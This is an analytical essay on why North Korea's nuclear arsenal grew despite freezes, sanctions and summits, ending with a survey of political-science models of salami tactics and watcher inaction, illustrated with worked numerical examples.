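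Former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang as a private citizen in June 1994 and agreed on the outline of a deal with North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung. Washington was openly discussing sanctions at the time, so the threat may have helped persuade Kim. The deal also offered him something he wanted, and the two influences are hard to separate.

### The eight-year freeze

The two governments signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea would shut down its facilities at Yongbyon and stop work on the larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium would deliver heavy fuel oil and build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to producing material for bombs. Before the new reactors were finished, North Korea had to dismantle its old ones, satisfy the inspectors and ship its used fuel abroad. The agreement also promised normal political and economic relations.

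The freeze held until late 2002, and it is the best evidence against the idea that North Korea's buildup went unchecked. During the freeze, North Korea made no new plutonium at Yongbyon and in effect abandoned its two larger reactors. The CIA had estimated that those reactors, once complete, could produce enough plutonium for dozens of weapons a year. North Korea is usually estimated to have assembled about 50 warheads in the decades since, so two or three years of that output might have matched its whole present arsenal. The country's economy was collapsing, and it might not have finished the reactors anyway. Even so, the United States spent about $400 million on energy aid to North Korea between 1995 and 2002, which is little for a result of this size.

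Access also helped settle a false alarm. In the late 1990s the US Defense Intelligence Agency believed that North Korea was building a secret nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. American officials negotiated a visit in 1999 and concluded that nothing there broke the agreement. Without the visit, Washington would have had to either ignore the site or act on a mistaken belief.

But the freeze had two weaknesses. The agreement postponed removing the used fuel from North Korea until much later, so the North Koreans could resume making bombs as soon as they sent the inspectors home. The shutdown also did nothing about centrifuges. By 1998 American intelligence agencies saw signs that North Korea was trying to obtain enrichment technology. The Clinton administration did not confront Pyongyang because the evidence was thin and the effort seemed small. The decision was reasonable at the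 time, but it let North Korea start on a second route to a bomb while the first was closed.

Both sides were also slow to do what they had promised. The US Congress disliked the agreement and was reluctant to pay for the oil, which arrived late. The light-water reactors fell behind schedule, and neither government opened the diplomatic office it was supposed to have in the other's capital. North Korea fired a long-range rocket in 1998, but the next year it agreed to stop testing missiles in exchange for some relief from sanctions. The two governments were close to a broader missile deal in late 2000, but Clinton's term ended before they could complete it.

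### How the freeze ended

The Bush administration was divided over whether to negotiate with North Korea at all. In January 2002 the president named the country as part of an "axis of evil", and a leaked Pentagon review soon listed it among possible targets for American nuclear weapons. By autumn there was much more evidence that North Korea was buying enrichment equipment. In October a State Department envoy, James Kelly, went to Pyongyang to confront the government about the purchases.

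According to Wertz, the North Korean official who met Kelly reportedly admitted to the programme, claimed a right to nuclear weapons and hinted that his government would bargain. North Korea later denied the admission. Washington declared the agreement broken and stopped the oil, though it could have kept the plutonium freeze in place while it negotiated about uranium. Some US officials had wanted to end the agreement for years. John Bolton, then in charge of arms control at the State Department, wrote in his memoirs that the uranium intelligence was "the hammer I had been looking for".

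North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and started reprocessing the stored fuel. A dispute over an enrichment effort whose size nobody outside the country knew had ended a freeze on plutonium production that inspectors could verify. Defenders of the decision say that North Korea had already cheated, and that paying it to honor only part of the agreement would have invited more cheating. They have a fair point about trust, but the decision led to North Korea having bombs within a few years.

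North Korea was now moving the fuel that had nearly led to war in 1994 to its reprocessing plant, and again the United States did not attack. Seoul was as exposed as before, and American forces were preparing to invade Iraq. Washington chose talks that included China, Japan, Russia and South Korea, thinking a larger group would put more pressure on Pyongyang. Its stated aim was the complete, verifiable and irreversible dismantlement of the programme. The talks made little progress for two years, while North Korea separated enough plutonium for at least half a dozen simple weapons.

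### The first test and the second shutdown

In September 2005 the six governments agreed on a joint statement in which North Korea promised to give up its nuclear programmes in return for aid and better relations. Just before, the US Treasury had named a bank in Macau as a money-laundering concern, and the local authorities froze about $25 million of North Korean money. The Treasury's action conflicted with US diplomacy. North Korea objected to the freeze, the talks stalled, and in October 2006 it tested its first nuclear device.

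The UN Security Council imposed sanctions within days, but the test also made the Bush administration more willing to compromise. Under a deal in February 2007, North Korea shut down Yongbyon again, inspectors returned and the Macau money went back to its owners. In 2008 North Korea blew up the reactor's cooling tower in front of cameras. It waited until 2013 to announce that it would restart the reactor, so the visible part of the programme had a second long pause.

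The agreement broke down over how to verify what North Korea had not declared. Its 2008 declaration covered plutonium but left out enrichment, work on warheads and help for foreign programmes, although it had secretly helped Syria build a reactor that Israel bombed in 2007. American laboratories then found traces of highly enriched uranium on the documents North Korea had handed over as proof of its plutonium record, and Washington asked for more extensive inspections. North Korea agreed orally but would not put the terms in writing, and in 2009 it expelled the inspectors and tested a second bomb. The IAEA has had nobody in the country since.

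### The hall Hecker saw

In November 2010 North Korea invited a small group of American experts to its nuclear site at Yongbyon. One was Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, who had visited the site before. His hosts showed him a new hall with rows of centrifuges, which they said numbered about 2,000. Hecker called it a "modern, small industrial-scale" enrichment plant. American agencies had suspected an enrichment programme for 12 years, but outsiders first saw a working plant because North Korea chose to show it to them.

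This made force both less useful and more dangerous. If North Korea could fit out a hall like this at its most closely watched site, it could have others elsewhere, and a strike on Yongbyon might leave much of the programme intact. North Korea also had a few bombs by then to retaliate with, although it probably could not have delivered one. Even without a strike, the year had been violent. An inquiry convened by South Korea found that a North Korean submarine had sunk a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors. North Korean artillery had also shelled an inhabited island.

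President Obama came into office willing to talk, but he wanted to stop rewarding North Korea for causing crises. His secretary of state, Hillary Clinton, called the policy "strategic patience". The United States would return to serious talks if North Korea showed that it meant to disarm, and would otherwise increase the pressure gradually. Defenders of the policy thought it was the least bad option. Some critics wanted talks without the conditions, and others wanted much harsher sanctions at once.

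The main attempt at a deal came on 29 February 2012, when North Korea agreed to stop nuclear tests, long-range missile launches and all nuclear work at Yongbyon, including enrichment, and to let inspectors back in. In return, the United States would send 240,000 tons of food. Within weeks North Korea announced a satellite launch, which it said did not count as a missile test. The United States disagreed and cancelled the food after the launch, which failed. In early 2015 North Korea offered to suspend nuclear tests if the United States and South Korea cancelled their military exercises, but the administration ignored the offer.

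The policy of patience limited Washington's concessions but did little to limit the arsenal. It might have worked if the pressure on North Korea had grown faster than the nuclear programme. Instead, the country's reported trade with China rose from about $2.7 billion in 2009 to $6.9 billion in 2014, its economy grew modestly, and its agents abroad became better at buying parts for weapons. China opposed the nuclear programme but cared more about keeping its neighbour stable.

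### The tests of 2016–17 and the Hanoi offer

North Korea tested two nuclear bombs in 2016. China and Russia now supported sanctions on its coal exports, one of its main sources of foreign money, but a loophole let most of the coal through that year. Kim Jong Un, who had led the country since 2011, then said he was preparing to test an intercontinental missile. In January 2017, Donald Trump wrote on Twitter that a North Korean nuclear weapon able to reach the United States "won't happen!"

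This was a warning line with no stated US response if North Korea crossed it. Later that year North Korea tested two types of intercontinental missile and a device it called a hydrogen bomb. The second missile appeared able to reach the whole continental United States. Experts were less sure that a warhead would survive the fall back through the atmosphere, so one could argue that North Korea had not quite crossed the line.

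The Trump administration considered force more openly than any administration since 1994. Trump threatened "fire and fury", and his national security adviser argued that ordinary deterrence might not work on North Korea. But forecasts now put casualties from a full-scale war in the hundreds of thousands, or in the millions if either side used nuclear weapons. The United States relied on sanctions and military displays instead, and China began to enforce the sanctions more seriously. At the end of 2017 Kim declared his nuclear force complete, and in the new year he offered talks.

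The pressure probably played some part in this, but Kim had also just shown that he could threaten American cities, so it was a good moment for him to stop testing and start bargaining. He met Trump in Singapore in June 2018 and signed a vague promise to work towards denuclearisation. North Korea demolished its test site in front of journalists, with no technical experts present, but it does not appear to have stopped making bomb material.

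At their second summit, in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle all the plutonium and enrichment plants at Yongbyon permanently. In return, he wanted the UN to lift the sanctions from 2016 and 2017 that hit the civilian economy. Trump refused. The American side wanted a plan for complete disarmament before it gave up its strongest sanctions, and Kim's offer would have left North Korea with its existing bombs, its missiles and any enrichment plants outside Yongbyon. The two sides did not bargain over a smaller exchange, and a last round of talks in Stockholm that October failed.

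The summits brought a pause in testing. North Korea fired no intercontinental missiles between late 2017 and March 2022, and it has not tested a nuclear device since September 2017. The harm done by refusing the Hanoi offer is harder to judge. North Korea has since built a large second enrichment plant at Yongbyon, which a working agreement would have prevented. But it might have built the plant elsewhere instead, where outsiders would have had more trouble finding it.

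Since then, governments have had fewer ways to put pressure on North Korea. President Biden offered talks without preconditions and got no answer. North Korea supplied Russia with ammunition, and later troops, for its war in Ukraine, and Russia supplied North Korea with more oil than UN rules allow. In March 2024 Russia, which had voted for the sanctions, vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored them. The veto shut down the main body that reported violations.

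### Were there chances to stop it?

In *Hinge Points* (2023), written with Elliot Serbin, Hecker argues that Washington made bad decisions at several turning points because it did not weigh the technical risks of ending a deal against those of keeping it. His clearest example is the collapse of the Agreed Framework in 2002. He thinks North Korea pursued diplomacy and weapons at the same time, shifting its effort between them as its prospects changed. Joel Wit, a former State Department official who worked on the Agreed Framework, also blames American decisions in *Fallout* (2025), a history of the failure to disarm North Korea.

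Their case rests on what North Korea did and said at the time. It shut down its reactor twice under agreements, and in 1992, 2000 and 2018 its leaders privately indicated that they could accept American troops staying in South Korea. In June 2013 it proposed high-level talks and said it was still committed to a peninsula without nuclear weapons. The Obama administration dismissed this as insincere because North Korea would not first reaffirm its 2005 promise. Nobody can know what the talks would have produced, but refusing them left the programme running.

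Other analysts doubt that any acceptable offer would have worked. In one reading that Wertz describes, North Korea's leaders trust only military power and made concessions to gain time and divide their opponents. In another, they want the bomb to force the United States out of the way and eventually subjugate the South. North Korea's conduct gives both readings some support. It sought centrifuges during the freeze, left them out of its 2008 declaration, and announced a rocket launch within weeks of the 2012 deal.

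Economic threats also seem unlikely to have worked. The government survived a famine in the 1990s. In 2020 it closed its own borders against Covid-19, and trade with China fell by more than 80 per cent. The following January, Kim admitted that his economic plan had failed and, in the same speech, listed many new weapons he planned to build, including a nuclear-powered submarine and missiles with several warheads. A government willing to cut off its own trade is unlikely to give up its main weapon because of sanctions, although sanctions can still make the parts more expensive.

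The two camps are partly answering different questions. The sceptics are more convincing on whether North Korea would ever have given up its last bomb, since it never came close to allowing the inspections that would have proved it. But two shutdowns and the unfinished reactors show that agreements could limit production, which supports Hecker and Wit's view that the arsenal didn't have to become this large. American governments often treated a limit as a failure because it fell short of disarmament, and they ended up with neither a limit nor disarmament.

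North Korea has said fairly consistently that it needs nuclear weapons because of American hostility, by which it means sanctions, criticism of its government and above all the threat of attack. A North Korean official said in 2013 that denuclearising the peninsula meant removing the American nuclear threat, and that North Korea would then disarm as part of worldwide disarmament. Its leaders also point to Libya, whose ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, died in a Western-backed uprising eight years after the country gave up its nuclear programme. Al Momento's *ONU confirma Corea del Norte expande su programa nuclear* (2026) reports that the foreign minister, Choe Son Hui, this month called nuclear weapons the strongest guarantee of the country's sovereignty.

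The fear behind this has a real basis. The United States kept nuclear weapons in South Korea for over 30 years, and DW's *North Korea quietly ramps up its nuclear program* (2026) suggests that the war on Iran gives Kim little reason to change course. But defence does not fully explain the programme. A 2022 law lets North Korea use nuclear weapons first if its leadership is in danger, and the government has since dropped its goal of peaceful reunification and named South Korea its "most hostile state". As North Korea builds more weapons for use against the South, the programme looks less like a minimum deterrent against Washington.

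### What the IAEA found in 2026

North Korea is now enlarging its enrichment plants openly. In June Kim visited a new one, and state media published photographs. Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea Builds New Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Facility, IAEA Says* (2026), a Reuters report, describes how the IAEA matched the photographs to a two-storey building at Yongbyon, using satellite images taken during construction. The building has room for up to 28 cascades. The IAEA also saw signs that a new annex at Kangson, an enrichment site near Pyongyang, had started operating in January.

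This is the building whose purpose CSIS could not confirm in April. Satellites had recorded its construction, but North Korea's publicity showed the inside.

The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told its board on 18 November about another extension at Yongbyon, this time to the older enrichment plant. Work began in mid-September, and the outside was complete by late October. Al Momento adds that the small reactor still appears to be running, more than 30 years after the first freeze, and that a newer light-water reactor has been operating since late April.

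The IAEA called the expansion a "serious concern" and a violation of Security Council resolutions, and its member states passed a resolution in September. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) quotes Kim's sister, Kim Yo-jong, dismissing their hopes of disarmament as "familiar silly talk". Trump has said he would like to meet Kim again, and Kim has said he would return to talks if the United States dropped its hostile policy and respected North Korea's nuclear status.

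### Why the warhead estimates differ so much

Nobody outside North Korea has counted its warheads, so analysts estimate how much plutonium and enriched uranium it has made, assume an amount for each bomb, and judge how much of the material it has turned into weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *North Korean Nuclear Weapons, 2024* (2024) gives separate figures for the material and the finished warheads. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, use a similar method and also look at each state's missiles and other forces. Jung (2025), in *North Korea may already possess 150 nuclear warheads*, reports a much higher figure from Lee Sang-kyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, a South Korean defence research institute. Lee based it on known production rates and the recent growth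 of North Korea's plants.

BusinessWorld's *UN watchdog says North Korea is boosting nuclear weapons capacity* (2026) gives Grossi's rough figure from April. The Asia Business Daily's *First U.S. President to Publicly Address Issue... Possibility of Including Tactical Nukes* (2026) reports the number Trump mentioned in August, the first a US president has given publicly.

| Who made the estimate | Date | Warheads | Further material |
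|---|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists | July 2024 | About 50 | Enough for about 40 more |
| Lee Sang-kyu, in Jung | November 2025 | 127 to 150 | Not given |
| Rafael Grossi, in BusinessWorld | April 2026 | A few dozen | Not given |
| SIPRI, in DW | June 2026 | About 60 | Enough for at least 30 more |
| Donald Trump, in The Asia Business Daily | August 2026 | 57 | Not given |

The lower figures are less independent than they appear. Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda worked on both the federation's estimate and SIPRI's. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons and Missile Programs* (2026) repeats outside experts' figures of 50 and 90. Trump did not say where his number came from.

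The estimates differ partly because they count different things. The figure of 50 or 60 covers warheads that North Korea has probably assembled. Lee's figure is based on how much material the country can produce, so it is fairer to compare it with the 90 warheads that the federation thought possible in 2024. That still leaves a difference of 37 to 60 warheads.

Uranium accounts for most of the remainder. Lee thinks only 15 to 19 of the warheads use plutonium. In 2024 South Korea's intelligence service said North Korea had about 70 kilograms of plutonium, enough for 11 to 17 bombs at four to six kilograms each. These two South Korean estimates roughly agree, as one would expect, since the plutonium comes from one small reactor that satellites have watched for decades. Lee's estimate of about 115 other warheads depends on how much uranium North Korea has enriched, which is much harder to check.

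Financial News' *North Korea Appears to Have Secured the Largest Nuclear Enrichment Facility* (2026) gives rough numbers of cascades: 12 in the older Yongbyon plant, about 24 at Kangson and up to 28 in the new building. But the IAEA could not confirm how many centrifuges each cascade contains, how well they perform or how much of the time they run. An analyst estimating total output has to multiply these unknowns together for every year since the plants opened. If the centrifuges ran for half as many hours as assumed, the estimate would be double the true output.

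North Korea may also have enrichment plants that nobody has counted. The Korea Times lists a third suspected enrichment site, at Kusong, and a South Korean minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment plants. The IAEA's public findings this year cover only Yongbyon and Kangson.

How fast the arsenal will grow is just as uncertain, though nobody doubts that it will. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) cites an estimate by VERTIC, a research group on treaty verification, that the three plants could make a combined total of about 375 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium a year. At 25 kilograms per bomb, that would be enough for 15 more bombs a year. Lee expects about 200 warheads by 2030 and more than 400 by 2040.

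The uncertainty would matter a good deal to a government that wanted to set a limit. If Washington and Seoul had said in 2024 that they would act when North Korea reached 100 warheads, they would have had to act a year ago by Lee's figures, but by SIPRI's North Korea would still be 40 warheads short of the limit today.

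## Why might a watcher who understands each step still let it pass?

A government watching a buildup usually decides whether to intervene one step at a time. It compares what it expects to lose by stopping the next step with what it expects to lose by letting the builder go on. When the steps are small and stopping them is dangerous, waiting can be the better choice every time, even for a government that knows where the steps may lead. Political scientists have worked out this reasoning in some detail, partly using algebra, and China's islands and North Korea's arsenal are a fair test of it.

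### Threats that do not cover small steps

Schelling argues that a government can try to deter a challenger by threatening to fight for a border, but it cannot list every violation in advance, and it will not start a war because a few drunken soldiers wandered across. The threat does not apply below some level of trespass, and usually neither side knows exactly where that level is. A challenger can probe for it by stopping a convoy or flying over the border, then calling this an accident if anyone resists and doing more of it if nobody does.

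*Credible Commitments*, an account of Cold War deterrence, describes an imaginary Soviet advance of this kind on West Berlin. After some border clashes, the Soviet Union sends in a division to keep things calm. The route to the city then closes, supposedly as an exercise of sovereignty, and East Germany offers to supply the people who are cut off. Each move is explained as something less than an invasion, but by the end Soviet troops hold Berlin.

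Altman's research suggests that challengers often use this gap. The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018) gives his count of 112 seizures of territory by fait accompli between 1918 and 2016. In slides published by NSI (2018), an American research company, he warns that a credible threat against open attack may not deter a fait accompli, and that declaring a clear policy does not solve the problem. He thinks the best tool is often a tripwire, such as troops stationed where a challenger cannot advance without fighting them. But sending troops can provoke the other side, and the place may not be worth the risk.

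Neither buildup left much room for a tripwire. China built on reefs it already held and North Korea built on its own soil, so neither had to get past foreign troops. The nearest equivalent was the inspectors at Yongbyon. North Korea could not reprocess its stored fuel without openly breaking with them, but when it did so, no country responded with force.

Timing also worked against the watchers. Schelling distinguishes deterrence, which keeps someone from starting, from what he calls compellence, which makes someone act or stop. A government can deter by setting up a threat and waiting, but to compel, it has to start doing something painful and set a deadline, because without one the threat is "only a posture". By the time the Pentagon asked China to stop work at Fiery Cross in November 2014, the dredgers had been there for three months, and Washington set no deadline. At Scarborough Shoal,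 where China had not started, the American threat may have worked. But Trump's tweet in January 2017 was also about something North Korea had not yet done, and it failed within the year, which suggests that acting early does not help much if the other side doubts that anything will follow.

The small size of the steps can't be the whole explanation, because large, unmistakable steps did not meet a much tougher response. The watchers responded to the new island at Fiery Cross and the 2006 nuclear test with patrols and sanctions. Schelling's account therefore explains the early steps better than the later ones. Small steps also don't always succeed. Schelling mentions Soviet moves in Cuba, which went on for a long time before they provoked a crisis, and according to US Army War College Press' *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis*, such land grabs frequently end in armed conflict.

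### When is a step worth undoing?

In *Salami Tactics*, the political scientist Richard Maass turns the watcher's choice into a formula. A builder has just taken a step, and the watcher can accept it or retaliate. Accepting it costs the watcher some influence, *i*, and also whatever further losses it expects to follow, *x*. Retaliation costs *r* and reverses the step with probability *v*. If it fails, the watcher has paid *r* and still loses the rest. The watcher should therefore let the step stand when

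*r* > *v* × (*i* + *x*)

A rational watcher can accept a step that it resents and fully understands, because retaliating would hurt it too much or would probably fail. It may also think the builder will stop there.

Maass derives five conditions that favour salami tactics. Three come from this formula: the watcher would lose a lot by retaliating, the step is hard to reverse, and the watcher has little fear of what comes next. The other two are that the builder loses little by taking the step and expects further gains from it. The builder does best when it expects to go much further than the watcher fears, so it has a reason to understate its plans. China's assurances in August 2014 are what one would expect from such a builder.

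The formula fits the Spratlys fairly well. Retaliation risked a clash with a nuclear power, and once the sand was on the reef, nothing short of an attack would remove it. Until the summer of 2014, the watchers also had little reason to expect three large air bases. Washington feared North Korea's next step all along, so reassurance explains very little in that case. The danger to Seoul kept *r* high, and *v* fell as North Korea moved its fuel and built centrifuges nobody could locate.

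It would count against this explanation if a watcher let a step pass when it could have stopped it with little sacrifice and a good chance of success. The closest example is the end of the Agreed Framework in 2002. The freeze was holding back plutonium production at little expense, and Washington stopped the oil shipments anyway. Maass's model treats the watcher as one decision-maker with settled aims, but some American officials wanted to end the agreement for reasons of their own, so its formula describes American behavior poorly in this case.

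The same model helps explain why punishment alone often fails. Suppose the builder is sure that the watcher will retaliate, and write *y* for the further gains the builder expects, *c* for the cost of its step and *u* for the punishment. It will still go ahead if

(1 − *v*) × (*i* + *y*) > *c* + *u*

Sanctions raise *u* but may leave *v* close to zero, so a builder that wants the prize badly enough accepts them. Maass thinks this probably happened in Crimea in 2014, when Russia could expect sanctions but also expected to keep its naval base at Sevastopol and block Ukraine from joining NATO. North Korea's tests under sanctions fit the same pattern. Evidence that builders regularly gave up valuable programmes because of penalties that did not threaten the programmes themselves would count against this account.

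### Ten steps that cost five each

In an invented example, a builder may take ten steps, and the watcher loses 5 units from each, or 50 from the whole series. Stopping the builder at the start is certain to work, but the watcher loses 20 units by doing so. The watcher thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the builder will complete the series and, for simplicity, ignores the chance that the builder will stop partway. Its expected loss from waiting is 30 per cent of 50, or 15, which is less than 20, so it waits.

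After four steps, the watcher has raised its estimate of the chance that the builder will finish to 70 per cent. But it has already lost 20 of the 50 originally at stake, so its expected further loss is 70 per cent of the remaining 30, or 21. The builder has fortified what it has, and stopping it would now mean losing 35. The watcher therefore waits again, and eventually loses all 50.

If the watcher had been certain at the start, it would have given up 20 to save 50. It calculated correctly at both points, but by the time it had enough evidence, acting on it was no longer worthwhile. After four steps, even a completely certain watcher would have had to give up 35 to save the remaining 30.

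Changing one number at a time shows what the result depends on:

| Change | Expected loss and cost of stopping at the start | Expected loss and cost of stopping after four steps | When the watcher acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 against 20 | 21 against 35 | Never |
| The chance of completion at the start is 50%, not 30% | 25 against 20 | Not reached | At the start |
| Stopping costs 10 at the start, not 20 | 15 against 10 | Not reached | At the start |
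| Stopping still costs 20 after four steps | 15 against 20 | 21 against 20 | After four steps |
| The watcher is certain after four steps | 15 against 20 | 30 against 35 | Never |
| The tenth step costs 55, not 5 | 30 against 20 | Not reached | At the start |

At the start, the watcher should act if it thinks the chance of completion is above 40 per cent, because 40 per cent of 50 is 20. So a modest improvement in forecasting would change its decision early on, but even a large one would not change it later. Preventing the loss from stopping the buildup from growing would help as much as better forecasting, because the watcher could then wait for the evidence before acting.

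Waiting may also be the right policy on average. Suppose the watcher faces ten such series and its 30 per cent estimate is accurate. Stopping all ten at the start would cost 200. Letting them all run would cost 150, because seven would come to nothing and three would cost 50 each. Waiting saves 50 overall, but people looking at the three completed buildups will ask why nobody stopped them.

*Peaceful Uncertainty*, a modelling paper on why power shifts lead to war, supports the assumption that watchers begin unsure. Many earlier models assume that states know in advance how power will shift. In this paper's model, states have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and war becomes less common. A government estimating China's future capabilities in the Spratlys from its past ones would have started from seven small outposts and no runway.

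The example fits the Spratlys until about August 2014. By then the watchers had good evidence of what was coming, and nearly everything was still at stake. The example can explain why they kept waiting only if the risks and harms of stopping China were already too great. That is easy to believe for the Philippines, which could not have stopped China by force, but it is a guess for the United States, because nobody tried a firm threat early on and found out what stopping China would involve.

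North Korea is closer to the table row where certainty makes no difference. Fear of a wider war held Washington back in 1994, and better intelligence would not have made that war less destructive. Evidence that American leaders held back even though they were confident they could strike without heavy losses would count against this reading.

### Why give way slowly instead of fighting?

The ten-step example leaves out the possibility that each gain may also make the builder stronger and the next step harder to resist. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, shows that even a watcher who foresees this often will not fight at once.

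In his model, two states, here called the builder and the watcher, share a territory. In each round, the builder announces a new division, and the watcher accepts it or goes to war. The winner of a war takes the whole territory permanently. The odds of winning depend on how much territory each side held in the previous round, because the builder has not yet had time to turn its latest gain into strength. If the watcher accepts, the builder enters the next round stronger.

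In an example with invented numbers, the two sides each start with half the territory, and a state's chance of winning a war equals its share. Holding all the territory for one round is worth 1. Each round counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before, so holding all of it forever is worth 10. A war lowers the watcher's payoff by 2.

If the watcher fights at once, it has an even chance of winning 10, so it expects 5 minus the 2 it loses by going to war, or 3. If the builder takes 2 per cent of the territory and the watcher accepts, the watcher keeps 48 per cent this round, worth 0.48. Next round it could still fight, with a 48 per cent chance of winning, and expect 4.8 minus 2, or 2.8, which is worth 2.52 today. Altogether it expects 3, the same as from fighting at once, so it accepts. If the builder took 3 per cent, the watcher would expect only 2.9 from accepting and would go to war.

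The builder therefore takes 2 per cent and does the same in the next round. In Fearon's notation, the slice is *c*(1 − δ)², where *c* is the watcher's cost of war and δ is how much it values the next round compared with this one. After ten rounds the builder holds 70 per cent. The watcher has understood everything from the beginning, and it would not have done better by fighting in any round.

The watcher's foresight makes the builder take less at a time but does not stop it. If territory had no effect on the odds of winning a war, the builder could take 20 per cent in the first round, because the watcher would lose only the land. When land also brings power, the watcher resists much harder, and the builder needs ten rounds to take as much.

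The long-run outcome depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war. If a small gain brings a large military advantage, the weaker state loses nearly everything. If the advantage is small, the two sides settle into a stable balance, because the side giving ground values what it has left more and more, while its strength falls only slowly.

War becomes likely when one step brings a jump in power. Fearon's example is two states separated by a river, each fairly safe while it holds its own bank. With the numbers above, if losing 1 per cent of the territory cut the watcher's chance of winning from 50 to 30 per cent, accepting the loss would be worth only about 1.4, compared with 3 for fighting. The builder might promise to stop after crossing the river, but both sides know it would gain by breaking that promise.

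The Spratly islands fit the smooth version reasonably well, at least from Washington's side. No single runway much changed the likely outcome of a war between the United States and China, since American forces could probably destroy the bases. The change was larger for the Philippines and Vietnam, but a war with China would also have done them more harm. If a single island had suddenly given China control of the whole sea, and a watcher able to bear the losses of a war had still accepted it, that would count against the model.

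North Korea's first bomb looks like a sudden jump in power, so Fearon's model suggests that the danger of war should have been greatest just before it. That roughly fits 1994. But North Korea was moving reactor fuel again in 2003, and Washington turned to talks. The model can still explain this if war would have been destructive enough. North Korea's artillery already threatened Seoul, so the bomb added less to its ability to deter an attack than it would have for a country with no such weapon. This explanation is plausible, but one could make the model fit almost any outcome by adjusting how destructive war is assumed to be.

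### Does being seen hold a builder back?

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) studies arms programmes that would cause a large and rapid shift in power. One state decides whether to start such a programme. Its rival then looks for evidence of one and decides whether to launch a preventive war. If the programme is real and the rival waits, power shifts.

The rival's decision depends on the size of the shift, how likely the programme is to exist, and how much the rival would lose in a war. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it would lose 100 from the shift and 40 from a war. It should attack if it thinks the programme is more than 40 per cent likely to be real. If it would lose 120 from a war, it should not attack even if it is certain the programme is real.

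If the rival would see the programme and be willing to attack, the builder expects an attack and does not start, so visibility prevents both the buildup and the war. Monteiro writes in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* that when the investment is perfectly transparent, "peace always prevails". If the rival cannot see the programme, the builder may try to finish in secret and present the result as a fait accompli. Knowing this, the rival may attack on inconclusive evidence.

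Peace can prevail during a visible buildup for two different reasons, so it doesn't by itself show that the buildup is safe. The builder may hold back because it fears an attack, or it may build in the open because it knows the watcher would lose too much by attacking. Being seen deters a builder only if it believes the watcher would act.

China built its islands in the open. They did not shift the balance with the United States enough to justify a war, and China could see that. North Korea is a better test of the theory because only part of its programme was easy to see. While inspectors watched its plutonium plants during the freeze, North Korea turned to centrifuges, which it could hide. It showed Hecker its enrichment hall only after it had a few bombs, and by 2026 it was publicising a new plant. This is roughly what one would expect from the theory, since secrecy is worth less once the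 other side is unlikely to attack.

North Korea openly unloaded its reactor in 1994 while the United States had a serious strike plan, which is awkward for the theory. Perhaps North Korea did not believe the threat, or perhaps it wanted a crisis to get a better deal. Either explanation would fit the theory, but we would need to know what its leaders thought to confirm one. A builder that kept working in the open while convinced an attack was coming would count against the theory.

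A warning line can make a threat easier to believe, but the watcher has to choose where to draw it. Altman and Miller point out that a government worried about nuclear weapons might draw it at enrichment, at a test or at a finished weapon, and they study how a proliferator can exploit the weaknesses of each. North Korea's centrifuges fell outside a freeze designed around plutonium. A line at testing would have had a different weakness, since North Korea had probably separated enough plutonium for several bombs before its first test.

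Watchers can also choose something between attacking and doing nothing. *Hedging for Better Bets*, a paper on how declining states should treat rising ones, models one such option, limited containment. Containment gives a hostile state less to gain by pretending to be friendly, so friendly behaviour becomes better evidence of friendly aims. In this model, preventive war is rational only when the watcher knows that the two sides' goals are incompatible. American patrols and base agreements in the Philippines look like this kind of hedging. The model fits North Korea less well, because few people in Washington doubted its hostility, and the harm a war would do seems to have mattered more than uncertainty about aims.

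### Why each watcher may wait for another

Fearon's model has only two states, and he notes that adding more could complicate the results. In another invented case, three governments each expect to lose 10 from a buildup that any one of them could stop by spending 20. Together they would save 30 by spending 20, but none will spend 20 alone to save 10. They could split the cost, but each has a reason to free ride, because it would do better still if the other two paid.

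Governments can fail to stop a buildup even when each has enough at stake to act alone. Suppose each expects to lose 25 if the buildup continues and 20 if it stops the builder itself. A single watcher would act. With two watchers, each would prefer the other to do it. If they cannot agree on who goes first, and both reason in the same way, each will act only if it thinks the other is at least 80 per cent likely to do nothing. In equilibrium, each acts only 20 per cent of the time, so there is a 64 per cent chance that neither does. With five watchers, the chance that nobody acts rises to about 76 per cent, even though the group has more resources than a single government.

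An alliance can solve this by deciding in advance who acts and who pays. Without such an agreement, a victim may find itself alone. Maass describes how Spain was losing Florida to the United States piece by piece in the 1810s and hoped the other European powers would help. They met in October 1818 without inviting the Spanish king and agreed to refuse military aid. Their refusal was only partly free riding, because Britain wanted trade concessions from Spain more than it wanted to rescue the Spanish empire.

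In the Spratlys, the governments with the most at stake did not have the most power. The Philippines wanted the work to stop but could not stop it, while the United States had the navy but no claim to the reefs. Vietnam wanted China to stop but would not limit its own building, which is close to textbook free riding. But Antelope Reef suggests that free riding was not essential to the outcome. Vietnam had by far the most obvious reason to object there and few others to leave the job to, yet it only protested. The risks of confronting China seem enough to explain that on their own.

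With North Korea, the watchers disagreed about which risks mattered. China wanted a stable neighbour and was slow to enforce sanctions that might threaten that stability. The United States would have decided whether to launch an American strike, but South Korea would have suffered most of the casualties. The free-rider explanation would look weak if the watchers had agreed on how to share the burden and still failed to act. The Agreed Framework partly tests this, because the United States and its partners shared the cost of a response and production stopped for eight years.

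### Is "salami tactics" only a label for buildups that succeeded?

The phrase comes from the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s that he had beaten his rivals by getting them to cut off one part of their own party after another, "like slices of salami". He may have planned it that way, or he may have taken his chances as they came and called them a plan afterwards.

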